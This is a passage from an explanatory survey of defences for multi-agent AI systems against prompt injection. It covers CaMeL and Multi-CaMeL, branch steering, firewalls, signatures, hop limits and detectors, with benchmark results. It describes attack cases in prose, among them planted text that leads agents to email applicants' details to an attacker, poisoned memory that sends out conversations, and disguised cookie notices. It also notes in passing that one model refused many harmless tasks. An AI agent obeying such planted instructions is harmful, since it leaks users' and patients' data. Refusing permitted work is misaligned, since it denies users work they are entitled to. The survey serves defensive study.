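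The relay game was hard to detect because each agent saw one message arrive and one leave, which also happens when a colleague passes on a legitimate request. The false auditors were hard to detect because their target couldn't see that the same person had registered all three accounts. It could read every message they sent, but the registration information was in the platform's records.

The platform's operator is in a better position, but searching for copies of the same text would have missed the go-between's questionnaire. The operator would have to follow the information from one agent to the next even when the wording changed.

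But an agent can stop its own part in an attack without seeing the whole attack. The agent with the medical schedule could have refused to share it with any other agent without its principal's permission, whatever the reason.

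## Defences that stop outside data from becoming instructions

The false error on the home-care provider's page worked because agents passed its text along until one of them treated it as an instruction. Training models to ignore instructions in what they read makes this less likely. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round such training. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security in the software around it. CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a single agent.

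### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing an agent's work between two models. One, the planner, sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The other, the reader, handles outside text and has no tools. Suppose the nurse asks the agent to email the provider named in a patient's referral to ask when care can start.

1. The planner writes a program before either model has seen the referral:

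```
referral = read_referral()
address = reader("Find the provider's email address", referral)
send_email(address, "When can home care start?")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the referral and stores it under a name, so the planner never sees the contents.
3. The reader looks for the address. A planted instruction in the referral may fool the reader, but the reader can only return a value.
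4. The interpreter tags each value with its provenance (where it came from and what it passed through) and with who may read it. The address inherits the referral's tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. One policy might allow emails about patients only to addresses on the hospital's own list.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) compare several designs of this type in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They explain that the planner can safely direct the work because it refers to outside data only by name and never reads it.

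### Control-flow integrity

The first three steps give the agent control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues say an agent has this property if it can't depart from its plan. The plan is a program, fixed in advance from trusted information, that determines which tools the agent will call, and in what order, for any results the tools might return.

The referral in the example can't make the agent delete a file, because the program never deletes files, but it can still supply a false address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a program that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can rewrite the whole email, though it can't change the recipient. The policies in step 5 are meant to catch this kind of manipulation.

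Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the nurse tells the agent to carry out the requests in the ward manager's latest email, the planner can't list the steps without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limit of keeping planning separate from outside data.

A planner may get round the limit in a dangerous way. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL with its policies off on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that had an option for every tool and selected among them based on the file's contents, and an attack succeeded in two runs. The agent arguably kept its control-flow integrity, since every action was in the plan, but the plan allowed the file to trigger any tool.

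### How three protected agents leaked applicants' details

Peters-Gill and colleagues' system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send Slack messages and emails. Each agent ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both planner and reader. The user asked the system to summarise all the job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

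| Agent | How it receives the planted text | Effect on its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Database agent | As the result of a query | None |
| Orchestrator | As the database agent's answer, which its reader then summarises | None |
| Notification agent | As part of the orchestrator's request | Adds an email to the attacker |

CaMeL worked as designed in the first two agents. Their planners never received the planted text, and their programs were the same with and without the attack. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner treated the whole sentence as trusted and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the attacker's email.

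Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for cases where data that one agent correctly treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to the next. The same thing can happen inside one product. In an attack described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the attacker used a planted document to write instructions into the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app treated its memories as the user's own preferences and then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

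Running CaMeL on each agent stops attacks that need to change the plan of the agent that reads the planted text. In *OMNI-LEAK*, for example, text in a public table made a database agent open a private one. With CaMeL, the database agent's planner chooses which tables to open before it could see that text. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack five times against protected agents, and it failed each time. Five trials are weak evidence, since the original attack needed dozens of attempts to succeed on some models. The planner's early choice of tables is a better reason to expect the attack to fail.

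### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

The leak was not an accident of one set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem affects almost any hierarchy, by which they mean a tree of agents where each parent calls its children as tools and each child treats its parent as its user. They make two assumptions about what users can ask for:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request leads the agent to call that tool and return the result.
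- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request leads the agent to call the first and then call the second with an input that depends on the first one's result. The two tools can be the same, and either can be another agent.

The claim is that a hierarchy with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each of its agents has it individually. Because the hierarchy is a tree with at least two agents, any agent with such a tool, such as the hospital's web agent, has a parent or a child.

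If the web agent has a child, such as a booking agent, then by the second assumption some request makes the web agent read a page and then give the booking agent an instruction that depends on the page's content. The booking agent's plan therefore depends on untrusted data.

**If the web agent has a parent,** the orchestrator, then by the first assumption the orchestrator can ask it for a page and get the contents back. By the second assumption, some request makes the orchestrator call the web agent again with an instruction that depends on those contents. The web agent's second plan then depends on untrusted data, so text that the agent handled safely the first time can still compromise it.

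The proof shows that a dangerous request exists, but not that users often make one or that an attack on it would succeed. A planner might recognise a planted instruction in its parent's request and ignore it. The second assumption can also fail in practice. If the booking agent accepts only a provider's number and a date, its parent cannot pass it a sentence from a web page. This restriction wouldn't work for the notification agent, which has to accept free text because its job is to send messages.

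### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a fix, Multi-CaMeL, that splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction, and can refer to the values but can't see them. For example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the attached summary to Julie, and attach the summary as a value. The notification agent's planner would then write a program to fetch and send the summary, without seeing its contents.

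The orchestrator's planner might forget this and paste the summary into the instruction anyway, so the interpreter enforces two rules:

- An instruction to another agent must not depend on the output of any tool.
- A value keeps its provenance and its list of permitted readers when it passes to another agent.

The first rule restores control-flow integrity to the whole hierarchy. It stops a parent from building a child's instructions from tool output, so the proof's second assumption no longer holds. The top agent's plan then depends only on the user's request. Each child's instructions come from its parent's plan, so the children's plans also depend only on trusted information. The second rule isn't needed for this, but it lets the hospital apply one policy to a patient's address wherever the address goes.

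### What it stopped

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on the same 949 attacked tasks, which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had often failed without a defence. The tasks come from their benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, which adapts AgentDojo, a set of tests for single agents, by dividing the tools among two to four sub-agents. Dividing the tools barely affected how hard the harmless tasks were. Undefended models completed 71.7% of them on average, compared with 71.0% in AgentDojo.

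The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from putting CaMeL on each agent. Judging by the rates, only about nine of 4,745 attacks then got through. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that all of these were cases of boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them too.

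The 0.2% probably understates how much the gap between agents matters. AgentDojo's attacks came from tests of single agents, so nobody had designed them to keep working when passed from one agent to the next. An attacker who knew that each agent ran CaMeL would target that gap, as the researchers did in the job applicant example.

Similar caution applies to the newest models' results without defences, because Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks and attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might succeed. On the second point, Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't, but they had to hide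 the attack from the user.

### What planning ahead costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the defence's drawbacks on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They dropped 29 of the 141 tasks because the data needed to complete them didn't exist.

| | All five models | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success lost with CaMeL on each agent | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
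| Further loss with multi-CaMeL | 3.2 points | 0.85 points |

An organisation that has already accepted CaMeL's lower task success therefore has little reason not to add the separate channels. Deciding whether to use CaMeL at all is harder. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo with no defence, so for a model like that, only attacks outside the benchmark could justify the lower task success.

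Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can look something else up, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the parent's program continued without accounting for the change. CaMeL also needs someone to describe, once for each set of tools, the format in which each tool returns its results, because the planner has to write the code that handles those results before seeing them.

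Task success can also hide a loss of quality. In one MultiAgentDojo task, the user wants to send two people feedback on their websites. Peters-Gill and colleagues use a run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of multi-CaMeL completing this task safely. But the planner had written the feedback into its program before the agents fetched either page. The feedback praised the "clean design" of a site whose only genuine content was a line of introduction and an email address. The planner could instead have had the reader write the feedback from the page. The agents' plans would still have been safe, though the attacker could have influenced what the feedback said.

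### Limiting which agents can call which

Jha, Triedman and colleagues proposed a different defence, ControlValve, in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). ControlValve generates a graph of the permitted sequences of agent calls and blocks any run that departs from the graph. Each call must also satisfy rules that a language model writes for that step. The paper also shows that attackers can evade defences in which a model checks whether each action fits the user's goal, even when the model is advanced.

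ControlValve and CaMeL both fix the permitted paths in software, but ControlValve restricts calls between agents, while CaMeL shields the planner from outside data. A request for a provider's opening hours doesn't need the code agent, so ControlValve's graph for that request could leave it out. The false error message from the earlier hijacking experiments would then fail to trigger the code agent, even if it convinced the orchestrator. CaMeL would stop the attack sooner, by keeping the message away from the orchestrator's planner.

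The leak of the job applicants' details is harder for a graph to catch. The database agent, the orchestrator and the notification agent all acted in the expected order, and the damage came from an extra email inside the last step. A graph that covers only calls between agents wouldn't show anything wrong, so the defence would depend on the rules for that step. A rule that allowed only Slack messages would stop the email, but a vaguer one, such as "send the summary to the intended recipient", would leave the decision to a model. A graph does let agents keep reading one another's reports, so it may suit tasks in which they have to adapt to what they find.

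### Choosing among planned branches

Under control-flow integrity, outside data can determine which planned action an agent takes. Suppose the plan is to book the hospital's preferred provider, or a rival if the preferred one is full. The rival can plant a false notice that the preferred provider is full, and the agent will follow its plan and book the rival. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count it as a violation of control-flow integrity.

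The danger grows with the number of branches. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. CaMeL's programs averaged 3.7 branches on AgentDojo's tasks but 39.7 for computer use, because the planner had to allow for every window or pop-up the agent might meet. Many of these programs included a step to close cookie notices. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Neither checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code nor asking a second model reliably prevented such attacks.

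Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured how well a fixed plan protects an agent from branch steering. Their attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases (90.5%) against an ordinary agent and 65 of 74 (87.8%) against the adapted CaMeL, which followed a fixed plan but ran without data policies. The fixed plan made almost no difference, although the researchers had designed the attacks to work within one.

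COBRA attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any outside data. For example, a branch that books a provider might allow requests only to that provider's site, with the patient number the nurse supplied. Software outside the model checks every outgoing request against the current branch's limits. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's success on tasks without an attack. The team that built COBRA also wrote the benchmark, so tests by others would be more convincing.

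COBRA doesn't check whether the condition for taking a branch is true. If the nurse has authorised both providers, COBRA can't tell that the preferred one still has places. It can ask the user when permission for an action depends on something only an untrusted source can confirm. The hospital could also have the agent check the number of free places directly in the preferred provider's booking system, which the rival doesn't control.

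### What data policies would add

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests with the data policies off, which was reasonable because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose. The 0.0% is therefore a result for control-flow integrity alone, and the measured drawbacks don't include those of the data policies, which are half of CaMeL's design. Control-flow integrity alone can still leave an agent exposed. In the website task, the agent took the email address for one person's Slack invitation from her website, so an attacker who could edit the page might have had the invitation sent elsewhere without changing any agent's plan.

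*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance", but Garby and colleagues found that performance was not comparable when CaMeL's policies were on. They tested single agents on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when they were not under attack.

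| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Turning the policies on roughly halved CaMeL's task success rate with both models, though with so few tasks, each rate is uncertain by about 19 to 27 points either way. No attacks succeeded with the policies on, while attacks succeeded in one of 240 completed runs on GPT-5.2 and four of 382 on MiMo-v2.5 with them off. Two thirds of the task and attack combinations needed a tool that the plan would never call, so the fixed plan could usually defeat those attacks by itself.

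Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori. Its policies are always on, but its planner can approve a specific use of untrusted data in advance, such as paying the amount stated in a bill. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both failures came from one task, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking provenance can't prevent this because the user had asked the agent to trust that file.

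Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks provenance. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes", then changes it to "no" if a patient's record doesn't mention diabetes. When the record does mention it, the program skips the change, and CaMeL's interpreter doesn't mark the flag as depending on the record, even though the "yes" reveals the diagnosis. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter, so it has the same flaw, and in rare cases it might accept an instruction that depends on outside data. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that their own interpreter tracks these dependencies correctly.

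In a group of agents, restrictions on data can also spread further than they need to. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models. Once a simulated agent handles sensitive data, the agent and everything it later produces count as sensitive. They measured the share of tool calls this affected, since a policy might block those calls.

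In the simulation with five working agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending everything through a central orchestrator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with letting agents exchange data directly. A hierarchy with managers raised it by about four points. Giving all sensitive tools to a few agents helped, but no layout prevented the spread entirely. Multi-CaMeL should be affected less than the simulation suggests because it tags individual values instead of whole agents, but nobody has tested that with policies on.

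### Messages from another organisation's agent

Multi-CaMeL assumes that each agent has one parent, whose instructions it can trust because they ultimately come from the user. The home-care agency's agent doesn't fit this arrangement. It might ask the hospital's agent for the patient's medication list before the first visit. If the request arrives as an instruction, the agency can direct the hospital's agent, and so can anyone who hijacks the agency's agent. If it arrives as data, the hospital's planner never sees it, and the hospital's agent can respond only if the plan already allowed for such a request. Neither channel can express that the agency is entitled to ask for some things but not others.

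Peters-Gill and colleagues think their method could extend to agents with several parents, as long as each call starts without the history of earlier ones. They leave open how to protect agents that talk as equals, share a board or pass messages in a loop. Their general principle still applies: information shouldn't become more trusted just because it has passed from one agent to another. In a group chat, however, every post would count as untrusted data to everyone except its author's own side. This would severely limit what the agents could do together, because they couldn't act on one another's posts.

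*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking every message between agents with software that runs beside each agent and outside its control. The software would allow the message, remove parts of it, block it or ask a person, depending on the sender, the recipient, the content and the purpose. For example, it could allow a medication list to go to the home-care agency but block the same list from going to a restaurant. The design has not been tested, and it leaves decisions that depend on context to a model, which an attacker might fool.

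The hospital could also decide in advance what the agency's agent may ask for, such as a start date, a medication list or a change of visiting time. The reader would match each incoming message to one of these requests or to none. The plan would have a branch for each request, which would limit which patient it could concern and who could receive the reply. A hijacked agency agent could still request a medication list when nobody needed it, but the hospital would send only the list for a patient in the agency's care, and only to the agency's registered address.

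## Access limits, identity checks and detection

A fixed plan can't protect an agent whose job is to answer other agents as their messages arrive. The nurse's agent in the discharge chat has to read a colleague's request before it can decide what to do. The hospital can still limit what that agent can give away, check who is asking, and watch for signs of an attack.

### Tools and records limited by role

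If a web-reading agent has no tool for running code, nothing on a web page can make it run code. The software around the agent has to enforce this limit, because the agent may not follow a rule in its prompt. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, gave each agent in a six-agent system access only to its own role's tools, and no agent in their tests got past the limit. Attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%, because a hijacked agent can misuse the tools it is allowed to use.

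The limit can also depend on the task. In a small pilot, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) offered an agent about 2.4 tools per task. Planted instructions succeeded in none of 108 runs, compared with 14.8% in the ordinary set-up, mostly because the agent couldn't call the tools the attacker needed. But if a model picks the tools, an attacker can target that model, so fixed rules are safer. When one malicious tool's description included an instruction to always choose it, the model selected it in all 39 tasks.

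Role limits also fail when the attacker waits for a privileged user. In *OMNI-LEAK*, the database agent opened the private table because the current user was entitled to see it. The hospital could issue narrower permissions, much like Hardy's capabilities. For example, an agent could get the right to open one patient's record for one referral, and lose it when the referral is settled. But an agent that needs the address for its work could still post it.

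Tighter control can make agents less useful. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) took attacks that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them against three defences built into the surrounding software. Only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again, but the agents' success on harmless tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. Attacks adapted to those defences would probably have worked more often.

### Filters on outgoing messages

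An outgoing filter checks each message before it is sent. It can block unapproved recipients, which would have stopped the data theft by email in *OMNI-LEAK*, or remove any text that matches the patient's address. It is much weaker against paraphrases, and it can't stop an attacker who works out the address from answers that each look harmless.

When a filter uses a language model, an attacker can also influence its input, because the agent's reply may already reflect the attacker's messages. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a "data firewall" that has no access to the conversation and makes private data less precise before the agent receives it. For example, the firewall replaces a home address with "the Paris area" and an exact age with "adult".

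Attackers obtained private data in 5.5% of attempts against the system, compared with 67.3% against a filter that either passed each item whole or withheld it. The filter did badly because a travel agent needs some information about a client's budget, and the filter could only provide it by passing on the full details. The comparison overstates the data firewall's effect because the system also restricted incoming messages. Several vague facts, such as a region, a rare allergy and the dates of a trip, can also identify someone when combined.

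### Turning free text into fixed fields

The system's second firewall handles incoming messages:

1. A language model converts the outside agent's message into fields from a fixed list, such as price per night or cancellation policy.
2. Ordinary software checks the fields and deletes anything that isn't on the list or has the wrong type.
3. The software replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so instructions hidden in a hotel's name don't reach the user's agent.

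An attacker may fool the model in the first step, but the second step still checks the result. The result has no fields for urgency, flattery or instructions.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on travel-planning tasks with GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

| Firewalls in use | Attacks on private data | Attempts to manipulate the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
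| Data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Incoming messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is small enough to be chance. Plans made with both firewalls scored slightly higher for quality than plans made without them, perhaps because the agent had fewer distractions.

About three quarters of the manipulations that still worked involved a genuine product that the user didn't need, mostly in insurance. A false price would also get through if it was within a plausible range. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sales talk may make a fraudulent offer harder to spot.

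Home-care bookings would suit this method, because providers, dates and visiting hours fit into fields. A discussion of why a referral failed would not.

### Signatures and provenance logs

To sign a message, the sender's software computes a code from the text and a secret key, and the recipient's software verifies it. The check fails if someone altered the message in transit or sent it without having the key. An attacker can still drop or delay messages. They can also resend an old one unless each message includes a number or timestamp.

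A signature identifies the sender of a message but doesn't show whether the sender has been compromised. If an agent is deceived by a false error report on a web page, its request to run the attacker's program will still carry a valid signature.

A provenance log records which documents, tools and agents contributed to each message. Software could then refuse to run any program whose name came from a web page, however many agents had since repeated it. The log has to track information even after it is reworded, which is difficult when a model does the rewording.

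Logs also help show where a system stops an attack. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a traceable marker in planted text and recorded, over 950 runs on five models, whether agents read the marker, stored it, passed it on and acted on it. All the models read it every time, so any difference in safety arose at a later stage.

Telling a model where a message came from does little on its own to stop attacks. When Lee and Tiwari labelled messages with the agent that had sent them, the attack success rate fell by only 5%. The labels stopped every attack when combined with a second method that marked outside text, but those tests date from 2024.

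### Barriers to false identities

Signatures don't prevent Sybil attacks, because one attacker can create a key for each false account. A platform can make false accounts harder to create by verifying the person or organisation behind each agent, charging a deposit, or making new agents wait before they can contact others. It could also show which agents share a principal, in which case Microsoft Research's three invented auditors would have counted as one source. In voting, too, the Byzantine bound gives little protection unless each vote comes from a separate party.

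Identity checks keep out some honest newcomers and require people to reveal who they are. They also don't help if the attacker hijacks several genuine agents with different owners.

### What NIST and OWASP have published

NIST has started to address agent identity but is still gathering advice. In February, the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the subject. In the draft, NIST asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,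 now summarises those comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023, including 2026. It published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025, according to Galileo's *8 Red Teaming Strategies to Secure LLMs and AI Agents*. These lists help developers decide which risks to worry about, but they don't show how well any defence works.

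### Limits on hops and rates

A platform can't easily change how often agents comply with a self-copying message, but it can cap how many new agents each agent contacts. In the earlier example with k = 5 and p = 0.3, a cap of three would cut the average number of new victims per affected agent from 1.5 to 0.9, and the message would die out.

A cap on how many new contacts an agent can message can stop a message from spreading only if the cap never resets. A limit of three new contacts an hour slows the spread and gives people time to react, but the message can keep spreading in the next hour.

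A hop limit stops a message after it has passed through a set number of agents. If each affected agent leads to 1.5 new victims on average, a limit of three hops keeps the expected number of victims to about seven, compared with about 170 over ten hops. Software has to keep the count using a provenance log, because an agent that rewords the instructions appears to be starting a new message. The limit would also cut off legitimate tasks that need a long chain of agents.

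OpenAI has used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections that copy themselves, though only in simulations. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI plans to train future models against them, and that outside commentators recommend also restricting which agents can write files or send messages.

Rate limits and caps on message length also help against flooding and stalling, but they do almost nothing to protect an agent that gives away a record in its first reply.

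### G-Safeguard and quarantine

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, look for affected agents in the pattern of who said what to whom. After each round of conversation, their software does the following:

1. It draws a graph in which the agents are points and their messages are the lines between them.
2. It converts the text of the messages into numbers that represent their meaning.
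3. A graph neural network, trained on conversations with known attackers, estimates how likely each agent is to be affected. The estimate draws on what the agent's neighbours said as well as on its own words.
4. The software cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so the others no longer receive that agent's messages.

The table gives a few of the results. Each figure is the share of agents that behaved wrongly or maliciously.

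| Model, layout and attack | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, star, false answers | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o, chain, false answers | 22.0% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, tree, poisoned memory | 8.2% | 19.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, star, misused tools | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

G-Safeguard stopped most of the spread in the first three cases but didn't repair the original damage. In the last case, it made things worse, as it did with Claude 3.5 Haiku in all four layouts tested against that attack. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

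The method also worked on much bigger groups than the eight agents it had trained on. With 65 agents, the share of agents affected after three rounds fell from 50.8% to 11.5%, and with 80 it fell from 22.8% to 2.2%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard can act only after some agents are already affected. That may be soon enough when the harm is a false answer in a long debate, but a single message can leak a patient's address. G-Safeguard also has to read every agent's messages, which may not be allowed when the agents belong to different organisations.

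Attackers can also exploit quarantine. If the hospital's system isolates any agent that looks suspicious, a rival provider could try to make an honest competitor's agent look suspicious shortly before the decision. A milder response, such as holding the agent's messages for a second check, does less harm when the detector is wrong.

### Four defences on one system

Paul and Nandy tested four defences, separately and then together, on six agents that analysed financial documents. They used 14 types of attack, with 50 texts for each. The sanitiser in the table checks messages at every agent's boundary for the wrong format, excessive length or hidden instructions. The anomaly detector looks for unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

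| Defence | User's request | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detector | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Overall, injection success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Each defence was strong in a different area, which is a good reason to combine them. The exact figures are less reliable, because weighting the last row by the number of attack types gives 3.2%, not 4.2%.

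The result for signing is also hard to explain. The most successful attack between agents came from a compromised agent, whose signature should have been valid. Another attack flooded the recipient with text and worked 28% of the time with no defence. Paul and Nandy don't list flooding among the attacks that signing prevents. If flooding still worked as often with signing, the average for the four attacks in that column would be at least 7%.

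Even if the figures are right, they come from one system run on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). The researchers reworked failed attack texts to get past the rules in the prompts, but not to get past the four defences. They accept that attackers who adapt may do better.

The study reports an added delay of 225 milliseconds for a 15-message workflow, but not how many harmless tasks the agents still completed. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless inputs. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages, about 30% of harmless workflows would have at least one message flagged.

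### How often is an alert right?

The anomaly detector caught 84% of attacks that worked through the orchestrator. That sounds reliable, but most messages are harmless, and even a low rate of false alarms can swamp the real ones. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is hostile and that the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. Both numbers are assumptions, as the study gives neither. Out of 100,000 messages:

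| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 84 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |

Only 84 of the 2,082 alerts (about 4%) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be under 0.1%. If 1 message in 10 were hostile, as in a heavy attack, about 82% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

An alert that is right 4% of the time is still useful, because a flagged message is about 40 times as likely to be hostile as the average message. Such an alert can justify a second automatic check, but usually not shutting down an agent.

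Detectors also work less well when attackers adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters and other defences on a small model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Part of that gap may come from the test cases, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 chosen for being vulnerable.

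### Human approval

A person can stop an action that no rule anticipated, provided the software requests approval before the action happens and accurately shows what it will do. The software should display the actual recipient and data, because a hijacked agent could describe them misleadingly.

Human approval is limited mainly by the reviewer's attention. A nurse who had to approve 200 messages a day, at 20 seconds each, would spend over an hour on them and might well stop reading after the first fifty. Approval makes more sense for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a record to a new organisation.

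There is little direct evidence on how well approval works. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes approval in its design but tested it only in simulation. The paper also tested a warning in the prompt on a real, very small model, and the chance that at least one of ten attacks would succeed fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.5%.

### Training models to resist

Developers can also train a model to ignore planted instructions. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first used an automated attacker to search for strong injections, keeping the best of 240 tries. It then trained the model to answer a document containing an injection as the original model would answer the clean version. When attackers had 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, they succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against a model trained with an earlier method. The trained model did about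 as well as the original on nine tests of ordinary ability.

More attacks don't automatically make better training, however. In November 2026, Zorz reported on a study of two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, whose successful attacks the researchers used to retrain the same small model:

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, worst case | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

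Training on the larger collection left the model easier to hijack than training on the smaller one, though not necessarily easier than with no training. A gap of 19 to 11 could arise by chance about 10% of the time, but the larger collection did worse in three of the study's four set-ups.

The researchers suspect that the attackers kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those tricks and little else. Damianakis and Psounis cite an earlier test that supports this explanation. In that test, adding training attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

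The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still hijacked the agent in up to 10% of the same 40 tasks. Commercial models can be similarly hard to hijack. Damianakis and Psounis tried four adaptive attackers on Claude Haiku 5.5, and none succeeded in more than 6 of 97 scenarios.

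This training has a limit that matters especially in groups of agents. Chen and colleagues assume that the software marks which text the model should trust, but a message from the case manager's agent can't simply be marked as trusted or untrusted. The nurse's agent should act on some of that agent's requests and refuse others, and learning to ignore web pages doesn't teach it which to refuse.

### Which defences fit which attacks

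| Attack | Defences that help most | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text that takes over a tool | Role-limited tools, fixed fields, resistance training | Misuse of tools the agent needs |
| A colleague's request for private data | Record limits, less precise data, outgoing filters | Paraphrases, and details the task requires |
| Inference from several answers | Less precise data, shared logs | Combinations nobody foresaw |
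| Messages altered in transit | Signatures | Dropped or delayed messages |
| Requests from a hijacked colleague | Fixed fields, provenance logs, approval of serious actions | False values in permitted fields |
| False identities | Verified principals, one vote per principal | Real agents hijacked from different owners |
| Self-copying messages | Caps on new contacts, hop limits, quarantine | Harm to the first agents reached |
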